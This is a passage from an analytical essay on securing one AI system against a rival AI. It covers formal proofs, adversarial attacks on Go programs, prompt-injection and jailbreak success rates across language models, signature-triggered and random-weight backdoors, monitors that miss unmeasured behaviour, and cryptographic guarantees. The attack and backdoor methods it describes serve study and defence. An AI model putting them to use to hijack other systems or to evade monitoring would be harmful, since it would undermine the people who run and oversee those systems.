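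B's engineers can prove that an action needs the approval of several people. Suppose ten operators each have an independent 5 percent chance of giving in to A. If any one of them can shut down B's defenses, A has a 40 percent chance of finding someone who will. If three must agree, A's chance falls to about 1.2 percent. But the proof covers only the approval rule. The 5 percent is a guess, and the operators may not be independent, since a forged emergency order that convinces one of them could convince them all.

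Tegmark and Omohundro propose that secure hardware check each dangerous action against formal rules, which would leave people with less power to misuse. They also propose formal limits on who can change the rules, such as requiring a vote. Someone trying to subvert the system would then target the voters and the people who write the rules instead of the operators.

### What undecidability rules out

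Some writers argue that nobody could ever prove an advanced AI system safe, because no general method can answer certain questions about programs. Suppose a procedure could determine, for any program, whether it would ever perform some forbidden action. For any program *P*, one could build a new program that runs *P* in a sealed simulation and then performs the forbidden action. The new program performs the action if and only if *P* finishes, so the procedure would also determine whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the safety procedure can't exist. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a similar result for every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none do.

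*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explains why undecidability results such as Rice's theorem don't make security proofs impossible. They rule out a single procedure that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially if they designed it with a proof in mind. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. An AI system can refuse to run any program that comes without a proof of security. It will turn away some secure programs this way, but it doesn't have to accept an insecure one.

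The paper that CSER was answering had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs inside itself, which would bring the general problem back. CSER replies that engineers could build the AI so that it doesn't. The xv6 proof suggests another answer. Its kernel can run any program, and the theorem guarantees that none of them can corrupt the kernel's memory, so nobody has to predict what those programs will do.

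Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that proof is necessary on a different theorem from logic, Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which establishes that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that, because computers have a finite number of states, an attacker can violate any safety property that has no proof.

For a finite machine, every true security property has a proof in principle, because someone could check every state. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2<sup>8,600,000,000</sup> possible states, so the shortest proof might be far too long to write down. A system that has no proof may just have failed to find one. A proof also covers only the machine that the axioms describe. A cache-timing attack can succeed against a real chip even if the property was proved in a model without a cache.

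### The dispute over provably safe systems

Tegmark says in *Provably Safe AI* that the aim is to make harm impossible under the laws of physics, however intelligent the adversary is. Critics doubt that anyone can prove such claims about the physical world.

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive a proof, and that a proof would also need detailed data about the starting state of the world. In his example, engineers could verify that the Perseverance Mars lander's software had no bugs of certain kinds, but not that the lander would land safely or that none of its transistors would fail. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more radical doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on today's physics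 might lose its relevance when physics is next revised.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that anyone who proves something about the world must still show that their model of the world is accurate enough, and could instead spend that time directly on what might go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds singles out Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that machines for making DNA should require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so they could not write the model such a proof would need.

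Omohundro replies that physicists have a complete account of everyday phenomena in the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. Engineers have built millions of reliable bridges using simplified models and design rules, which a proof assistant could check. But physicists can't in practice derive the behavior of a bridge, or even of freezing water, from the basic laws alone. The design rules also assume that the designer wants the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that obeyed every rule and still had a fatal weakness.

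Omohundro's other reply is stronger. The near-term goal is to build software, hardware and procedures that adversaries can't exploit, and engineers can design all of these to make proofs easier. Where physical parts may fail, Omohundro would settle for a proven limit on the probability of failure and a design that contains the damage.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends a related research program, in which a verifier checks an AI system's outputs against a model of the world and a safety specification. The essay accepts that models are never exact but argues that they don't need to be. Let *R* be the set of everything the real system can do and *M* the set of everything the model allows. If all of *R* is inside *M*, and nothing in *M* breaks the specification, then nothing in *R* does either. For example, a model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below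 50 degrees can support a proof that a part which melts at 80 won't melt.

So B can use a crude model, as long as it includes everything that A can exploit. Nobody can prove that *R* lies inside *M*, because *R* is the real world. In 2018, *R* did not lie inside most models, because real processors leaked secrets in ways those models excluded. The essay therefore recommends monitors that compare the running system with the model and switch to a simpler, more cautious controller when the two disagree. It also suggests proving safety over short periods and renewing the proof before each one ends. Monitoring works well against accidents, but an adversary will look for behavior that the monitor doesn't measure. A monitor that recorded only a program's results would have missed the 2018 leaks through cache timing.

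B can measure how often a chip fails at random and prove that three chips will rarely fail together. That proof doesn't cover an attack by A, since A will choose whichever combination of conditions makes all three fail.

### What cheap proofs have changed

The objection that proofs take too much work has become weaker. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimated that the work of verifying a program grows with the square of its length, based on the 20 person-years spent on seL4's roughly 10,000 lines. It predicted that AI would make the work three to ten times faster over the next few years. By its formula, a kernel the length of xv6 would take about nine person-years to verify. Kaashoek and Zeldovich took 102 days, including the time to build their tools. Even if both worked full-time throughout, they were about 16 times faster than the formula predicts. Their proof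 also covers several processor cores running at once, which the essay had listed as an unsolved problem.

Size is still an obstacle. If the formula holds for large programs, which nobody has tested, verifying the 40 million lines of Linux would take 20 million person-years even at the faster rate. B would do better to run its critical functions on a much smaller system, or to divide the software into parts and prove each one separately.

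The objection about modeling the world is also weaker against a proof that B is secure than against a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. B needs a model of its own computers, which engineers designed to follow fairly simple rules, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to produce verified software. The objection still applies in full to B's power supply, factories and staff. It also applies to the parts of B whose behavior comes from training, and Hatfield-Dodds considers those parts far too large for existing verification tools.

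Security specialists seem to regard proof as one tool among several. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most to protect advanced AI systems. A strategy for deterring theft and sabotage came first. Formal verification came ninth in the top ten, below tamper-proof hardware for storing AI models and processors that keep data secret while a program uses it. The ranking partly reflects the concerns of present-day companies, which may have more to fear from spies and careless employees than B would.

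The premise that only proof rules out exploits therefore overstates what proof can do. Proof can readily rule out memory errors, which cause about 70 percent of security vulnerabilities according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*. But if B had 100 exploitable flaws and proof removed 70 of them, A could still exploit the other 30. To protect against those, B would have to prove many other properties and guard the layers where proof doesn't apply.

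Proof also pushes A toward attacks it can't test beforehand. A can test an exploit on a copy of B's software or on the same model of chip, but it has no similar way to test whether one of B's technicians will take a bribe. If the technician reports the offer, B learns of the attack before it begins. If A has to rely on corrupting people or factories, it will usually be less sure of success, so its chance of winning is more likely to stay below the level at which it would attack.

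## Whether the learned parts of an AI system can be secured

B's most capable parts are probably neural networks, and proofs about conventional software don't cover what a network has learned. A might find an input that makes a network open a connection or cancel an alarm, even though the code around it works as intended. A can rehearse this attack if it has a copy of the network, whereas it can't rehearse bribing one of B's technicians.

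A neural network is a long calculation that depends on numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough on a large set of examples. B's engineers can prove that a program carries out the calculation correctly, but the proof wouldn't show that the results are what they want. To prove that a network always recognizes a forged order, they would first have to define a forged order exactly, in terms of the characters in a message. If they could do that, they could write the check as ordinary code and wouldn't need the network.

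An adversarial input is an input designed to make a network give a wrong or harmful output. It can look harmless, because many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a very simple network multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.01, up or down to match the sign of its multiplier, raises the total by 1. That may change the network's answer, although few people would notice the difference in the picture.

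Engineers can at least state exactly that small changes shouldn't matter. A network *f* has a certified robustness radius *r* at an input *x* if there is a proof that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ closer to *x* than *r*.

This doesn't require a definition of the right answer, so a network can have a large certified radius around a picture it mislabels. It also doesn't cover inputs far from *x*, which A can send too.

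### A weak Go player that beats a superhuman one

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes AI attackers trained to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

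Researchers trained another attacker against the patched version of KataGo, using about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

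Letting KataGo search longer helped only a little. When it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. (FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives 76 percent.) A Go expert on the team learned the trick from game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. So being more capable than A doesn't guarantee that B is safe from A, and once somebody has found an exploit, much weaker parties may be able to use it.

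KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training, and the original attacker almost stopped winning. After being trained further, the attacker won 47 percent of games against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against each of three defenses: more training with ring positions, nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and a different type of neural network.

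| Defense | Positions the defender searches per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| More training on known attacks, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| More training on known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that won 81 percent of its games had used less than 5 percent as much computing power as the program it beat. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring trick, which a person can learn to avoid in a few minutes.

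The defenses did make attacks harder. That attacker's win rate fell to 4 percent when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might be a full defense. That would be true if the weaknesses were sparse, but nine rounds did not exhaust them.

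Go should be an easy case to secure, because the rules allow few moves and the programs train against an opponent from the start. But KataGo's network stayed fixed during these tests, whereas B could retrain a network after its first defeat if that defeat wasn't decisive.

### Language models under attack

An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read (prompt injection), or a user can try to talk the AI into breaking its rules (a jailbreak). Developers often tested defenses against a fixed list of old attacks and reported that almost none of the attacks succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defenses with attackers that adapted to each one, and most of the defenses failed more than 90 percent of the time. Two had stopped about 99 percent of the attacks on a fixed list, but the adaptive attacker beat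 both in over 95 percent of cases.

Recent models do better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, 500 attempts would have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but successes in the competition kept growing roughly in line with attempts.

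Automated attackers can make those attempts with little effort. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that one such attacker, given ten tries in tests on the competition's scenarios, succeeded in 4.8 percent of cases against Claude Opus 4.5 and 81 percent against the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini.

The best evidence about two advanced AI systems comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Google DeepMind had a team of 16 AI agents try to make another model take an action unrelated to its task, such as recording someone's blood pressure when its task was to book a tutor. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the attackers succeeded within 150 attempts, with older, weaker models at the top and newer, stronger ones at the bottom.

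| Defending model | Attacked by Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacked by the same model | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 83% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 13% |

Newer models are better at both attacking and resisting attacks. The middle column, where attacker and defender are equally capable, is the closest to A and B, and defenders there have improved a great deal. But when attackers had up to 320 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against itself in 34 percent of scenarios.

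These figures may overstate the danger. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's separate defenses against prompt injection and asked for harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse. Making B's network take one unwanted action is also far from a decisive exploit.

Greater capability doesn't by itself make a model resistant to attack. Within 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 95 to 99 percent of scenarios against Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which do well on ordinary tests of ability. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that more capable models were easier to attack. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), where the attacker hid instructions in the description of a tool, the five most capable models followed them more than 89 percent of the time. Some weaker models failed to do so only because the instructions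 were too complicated for them. Both results fit the idea that developers have to train models specifically to resist attack, as some have recently done.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreaks on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The success rate fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This seems to conflict with the Go results, in which a poor player beat a superhuman one, probably because the Go attacker trained for a long time against one particular opponent, while the language models relied on general skill at persuasion. If A has a copy of B's network, A can train against it in the same way.

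### What engineers can prove about a network

Suppose B's engineers list the inputs that A could send and the outputs that would be dangerous, then ask whether any of those inputs leads to any of those outputs. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that this problem is NP-complete, so every known method for solving it takes exponential time in the worst case.

The network is hard to check because of how its units work. A common type, called a ReLU, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If engineers knew which units were passing numbers on, the rest would be arithmetic that is easy to check. But 300 units have 2<sup>300</sup> possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Software can rule out many combinations at once, but not always enough.

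Verifying a neural network can be hard even when the network is simple. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification remains hard for networks with a single layer of ReLU units and one output. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), it is also NP-complete for networks whose layers are only four units wide. These results concern the worst case, so engineers might still be able to verify a particular network, especially one they designed to be verified.

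Faster methods give up some precision. One limits how quickly the network's scores can change. If the top answer leads the runner-up by 2 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 4 points per unit of distance, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer. Another method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the top answer gets a share *p* of the votes, the certified radius is

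*r* = *σ* Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*),

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. The engineers estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names these two methods as the current leaders for this way of measuring distance.

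Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. In 2023, FAR.AI reported that the best method, *DensePure* (2022), reached 77.8 percent on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, for a tiny change and 54.6 percent for a change three times as large. DensePure uses an image-generating model to clean up the noisy copies before the vote.

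Progress on ImageNet since then has been slow. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) reports 62 percent at a distance of 0.5 and 53 percent at 1.5. These appear to be the same distances FAR.AI used, though FAR.AI divides them by 255. A method in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reaches 32.7 percent at 1.5. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that methods using image-generating models, such as DensePure, still lead.

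Certification also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) retested DensePure and found that it labeled at most 68.4 percent of these images correctly, while the classifier inside it scores 88.6 percent on its own.

Even a distance of 1.5 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white changes three color values by 1 each, which is a distance of √3, or about 1.73. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who can turn a single black pixel white, let alone one who can write a whole message.

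### Whether some prompt always works

NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, published in June 2026, makes the much stronger claim that for any AI system with a finite set of rules, there is always some prompt that gets around them. If so, B could never secure a network that reads messages from A.

The proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) uses statements of the form "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a prompt that a policy blocks. For any *n*, the statement is true of all but finitely many prompts, because only finitely many programs are *n* bits or shorter. But for large *n*, nobody can prove it about any particular prompt. Suppose such a proof existed for *n* = 1,000,000. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found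 one, and output the prompt that the proof was about. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the proof it found.

This part of the argument is a well-known result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. But Vassilev's next conclusion, that some harmful prompts will evade any policy, does not follow from it. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without any information about that length. A system that refuses every prompt meets all the conditions of the theorem, yet no harmful prompt gets past it. The same is true of a system that accepts only 1,000 approved requests. Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has the same gap.

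NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. It recommends continually searching for new attacks, fixing the weaknesses they reveal, planning for quick recovery, and making attacks too expensive for attackers. The tests on language models are reason enough to follow this advice. But a cost that deters criminals may not deter A, which could gain half the world's energy.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

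Whoever trains a network can plant a backdoor in it, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) described two ways to plant one that no efficient test can find, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

One way to plant a backdoor in a network uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The planter adds a component that checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the network gives the output the planter wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. The planter can turn almost any input into a trigger by adjusting those details. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see anything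 unusual, but someone who examined the network's weights might notice the extra component.

The other construction stays hidden even from an inspector who can see all the weights and training data. It applies to certain simple networks that start from randomly chosen weights. The planter draws those weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the network's answer by altering the input slightly, but the weights look random to everyone else. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer, and their proof doesn't extend to large language models.

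Suppose A gives B a full copy of its network to show that it doesn't plan to attack. If B inspected the network and found nothing wrong, that would be weak evidence, because A could have planted a trigger that makes the network attack on command. B would face the same risk if it used a network that A had trained. To rule out the construction with random weights, B would have to make sure A hadn't chosen the random numbers, for example by supplying some of them itself and checking that A used them.

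B can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) does this using known patterns in the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer to *x* is some fixed multiple of *x*, in arithmetic that wraps around from 999 to 0. B picks a random number *r*, runs the network on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each input on its own is a random number, so a trigger that A has hidden in *x* never reaches the network. If the network is wrong on 1 percent of all numbers, the result is wrong at most 2 percent of the time, and B can reduce this by repeating with new values of *r* and taking the most common result.

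The method works only when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that versions of it work for answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, among others. No such pattern is known for questions like whether B should believe a message.

### A forecast from 2023

In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45 percent chance that they would solve it afterward, and a 35 percent chance that they never would. It expected much more money and automated research to go into the problem once a large part of the economy depended on vulnerable AI. It also noted that codebreakers had defeated one cipher after another for centuries before modern ciphers held up. Its main reason for thinking the problem might never be solved was that progress in AI helps attackers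 as well as defenders.

The Gemini results are consistent with both outcomes. Attacks between equally capable models have become much less successful, but the newest model's attacks on itself can still succeed.

### A proven shell around an unproven network

If B can't secure its networks, it can limit what they receive and what they can do. B's engineers could enclose each network in a small proven program, like the Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. The proof would hold even if A had taken complete control of the network. Kurakin and colleagues also advise against relying only on more resistant models, and mention system designs such as CaMeL, in which the model that plans the work never reads untrusted material and the model that reads it can't take actions.

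Limiting inputs works very well when they need to convey only a few simple facts. Suppose A may contact one of B's networks only by filling in a form with 20 yes-or-no questions. There are about a million ways to fill it in, so B could test them all in 12 days at one per second. With 40 questions, the same test would take about 35,000 years. If A can write freely, B can't test more than a tiny fraction of the possible messages.

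Limits on a network's actions can contain the damage if a rival hijacks it. A network that trades energy for B might be allowed to transfer at most 0.1 percent of B's supply per day. If A hijacked it and B audited its trades weekly, B would lose at most 0.7 percent before noticing.

Pérez-Acle (2026) argues in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that the shell needs a checkable list that includes every action it must allow and none that it must refuse. The shell doesn't have to recognize every safe action, because B can refuse whatever it can't show to be safe, just as it can refuse programs that come without a proof.

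The rules also have to cover sequences of actions. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each step is routine, but together they amount to ransomware. B's engineers could prevent this with a rule that the network may never delete the last readable copy of a file, but they would have to think of that rule in advance.

It is much harder to protect B against a network that fails to act. If B relies on a network to recognize an attack, A can look for an input that makes the attack seem harmless, just as KataGo predicts a win until its ring is about to be captured. A shell can block bad actions, but it can't improve the network's judgment. B could add simple proven rules, such as switching to a backup when a data center stops responding for ten seconds, but these would catch only the kinds of attack that engineers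 had anticipated.

B could also run several different networks and act on the output that most of them give. The attacker that beat KataGo won only 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had never trained against. But people who understood the ring trick used it to beat those programs too, so different networks can share a weakness that a more careful attacker would exploit.

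How much a shell helps depends on what B needs the network for. If the network writes software, the shell can require a proof before installing it, so B can get a lot of useful work from the network without trusting it. The shell has no similar way to check a decision to retaliate. If the network can launch weapons on its own judgment, an attacker who controls it may be able to launch them, or prevent a launch when B is under attack. B can avoid relying on the network by leaving that decision to simple rules or to people, but it will then respond less intelligently or more slowly.

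## What cryptography can guarantee between rivals

A proven shell around B's networks won't help if A can forge the commands that reach it. Cryptography lets B detect forged commands and keep its messages secret. Cryptographic methods can have security proofs too, but most of these proofs assume, without proof, that certain problems are hard to solve.

### Secrecy without assumptions

The one-time pad is a cipher that doesn't depend on any such belief. Suppose one of B's data centers sends another a message *m*, written as a string of bits. Both hold a random string *k*, as long as the message, that nobody else has seen. The sender transmits *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, flipping each bit of *m* where *k* has a 1, and the receiver flips the same bits back.

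If A intercepts *c*, it learns only the length of the message. For every message of that length, exactly one *k* would have produced *c*, and all of these keys are equally likely. A could try every key, but it would get every possible message and have no way to tell which one B sent.

This kind of security is information-theoretic, meaning that it holds however much computing power the attacker has. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that any cipher this secure needs a key at least as long as the message, which makes such ciphers inconvenient. The data centers must also share the key in advance and never use it twice, because reuse exposes messages, as it did in the 2017 attack on Wi-Fi.

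The pad doesn't stop A from changing a message. If A knows which bit means "fire" or "hold", it can flip that bit without knowing the key. B can detect this, again without any assumption about computing power. For each message, the data centers share two more secret random numbers, *a* and *b*. The sender treats the message as a number smaller than some large prime *p* and attaches the tag

*t* = *am* + *b*,

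keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. After A has seen one message and its tag, every value of *a* is still equally likely, because exactly one *b* fits each of them. To attach a valid tag to a different message *m*′, A would have to add *a*(*m*′ − *m*) to the old tag, so it has to guess *a*. Its chance of success is 1/*p*. If *p* is about 10<sup>38</sup>, this is negligible.

B could protect a few critical links this way, such as the one that carries orders to retaliate, by sending disks of random numbers to each end under guard, but it can't do the same with a party it has never met.

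### What a cryptographer proves

Most cryptography uses short keys and provides only a conditional guarantee. Suppose B uses a program *G* to stretch a 128-bit key into a string as long as the message, and uses that string as the pad. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key, so B has to assume that a realistic attacker can't tell *G*'s output from truly random bits. Given that assumption, the proof of security takes four steps.

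1. Suppose A has a program that can break the cipher. Shown an encryption of one of two messages, it guesses which one with probability ½ + *ε*, where ½ would be pure luck.
2. Build a tester that takes a string of unknown origin, uses it as a pad to encrypt one of the two messages at random, and runs A's program on the result.
3. If the string is truly random, the cipher is a one-time pad and A's program is right half the time. If the string came from *G*, the program is right with probability ½ + *ε*.
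4. The tester can therefore tell *G*'s output from random bits with an advantage of *ε*. If no realistic tester has an advantage above, say, one in a trillion, *ε* can't be above that either.

This argument is a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Here that problem is recognizing *G*'s output. For other schemes it may be finding a short route between points in a lattice, a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions.

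The earlier proof about the ten-slot table covered every input, however clever the attacker was. A reduction covers only attackers with limited computing power, and it allows them a tiny chance of success. It also applies to a mathematical scheme, so it doesn't rule out bugs in the code that implements the scheme. B therefore needs both a reduction and a proof that its encryption program follows its specification, since the second proof alone wouldn't show that the cipher is hard to break.

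### Why longer keys defeat faster computers

Suppose a rival system can test 10<sup>18</sup> keys a second. In a year it tests about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> of the 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible 128-bit keys, so its chance of finding the right one is about 1 in 10<sup>13</sup>. Each bit added to the key's length halves that chance.

Longer keys add little work for B. AES, the most widely used cipher for parties that share a key, scrambles the data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore gives B about 40 percent more work, but it makes A's search 2<sup>128</sup> times longer. A large quantum computer could search in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, but a 256-bit key would still require about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. If A could only guess keys, its chance of winning would stay far below the lowest attack threshold in the earlier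 table.

Most software security has nothing like this. B chose its key at random from a set of known size, but nobody knows how many flaws a large program has. A also learns almost nothing from trying a wrong key, even one that differs from the right key by a single bit. An attacker searching for flaws gets more feedback, because a crash can show where to look. The password check that stopped at the first wrong letter gave the same kind of feedback.

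B also cannot make a program harder to attack just by making it longer, because more code usually means more flaws. In 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* classified defenses for learned systems as either broken or never seriously attacked, and suggested that the same was true of most software.

### Centuries of broken codes, then AES

For most of history, codebreakers won. Counting how often each symbol appears can break ciphers that replace each letter with another, a method the scholar al-Kindi described in ninth-century Baghdad. The Vigenère cipher, which switches between several alphabets, lasted about three centuries before Friedrich Kasiski published a general attack in 1863. During the Second World War, Polish and British codebreakers read messages encrypted with the German Enigma machine.

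DES, which became the US standard in 1977, was broken mainly because its 56-bit keys were too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. At 10<sup>18</sup> keys a second, A would need less than a tenth of a second to find one.

AES replaced DES in 2001, and nobody has published a practical attack on full AES. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, 2026) that it has also withstood substantial secret testing by the US National Security Agency. AES is probably the best precedent for defenders winning a long contest against increasingly capable attackers.

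No one has proved that breaking AES is at least as hard as solving a famous hard problem. Cryptographers trust it because many capable people have tried and failed to break it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in cryptography should come from surviving rigorous scrutiny and adapting to new discoveries. If so, cryptography, the best precedent for lasting security, is evidence that something weaker than proof can be enough.

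The precedent covers only the cipher, but working systems usually fail because attackers steal a key, take over a computer that holds the unencrypted message, or exploit a mistake in the code. In 2006 a programmer changed the Debian version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, and accidentally removed nearly all the randomness from its keys. The keys were still full length, but there were only 32,768 possibilities for each type and size, so an attacker could try them all. Nobody disclosed the flaw for more than a year and a half.

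Encryption also protects a conversation only from outsiders. If A sends B a malicious file over a perfectly encrypted link, the file arrives intact.

### Is "provable security" a misleading name?

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007) that cryptographers' proofs inspire too much confidence. One of their examples is OAEP, a way of preparing messages for encryption that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published with a security proof in 1994. In 2001, Victor Shoup found that the proof established less security than people had thought. Other researchers repaired the proof for the most important case, but their reduction was less efficient.

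An inefficient reduction can make a correct proof nearly worthless. Suppose a problem takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps to solve, and the reduction turns any attack on the scheme into a solution that takes 2<sup>60</sup> times as many steps as the attack. The proof then guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2<sup>68</sup> steps, which a powerful attacker could manage.

AI has recently found more cases in which a cryptographic scheme failed even though the hard problem it was built on remained unbroken. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes tests in which AI models found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, an encryption scheme. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published schemes. One of these was meant to work like a digital sealed envelope, but the sender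 could open it to reveal any message.

Oded Goldreich's *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) replied to an earlier version of Koblitz and Menezes's paper. Goldreich rejected their view that theorems and proofs are often of limited relevance to cryptography, and accused them of misunderstanding research in the field. There are good reasons to side with Goldreich on the value of proofs. The usual remedy for a mistake in a proof is a more careful proof, and computers can now check every step. Reductions also let many schemes rest on a few hard problems, so cryptanalysts can concentrate on those. But Koblitz and Menezes are right that B should ask how efficient a reduction is and what kind of attacker it covers.

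### What nobody has proved

Nobody has proved that any of the problems behind these ciphers is hard. Such a proof would settle whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That question was still open in early December 2026. If P equals NP and someone finds a fast enough method, A could find any short key that it would recognize as correct.

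A proof that P and NP differ wouldn't give B a secure cipher. It would show that some problems have hard cases, but B needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. If only one case in a billion were hard, P and NP would still differ, yet A could find nearly all of B's keys. B also has to create each hard case together with its solution, since the solution is the key. Cryptographers call a function one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody knows whether such functions must exist if P and NP differ.

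Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, also requires a problem with a trapdoor, a secret that makes the problem easy for whoever knows it. Green points out that people have found only a handful of suitable problems and haven't studied them enough to be sure that no better attacks exist. Ciphers like AES don't need a trapdoor, so their designers can make them as messy as they like. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo coined the name Minicrypt for a world in which one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography is impossible. In that world, B could still protect its own links but would have to deliver the keys itself.

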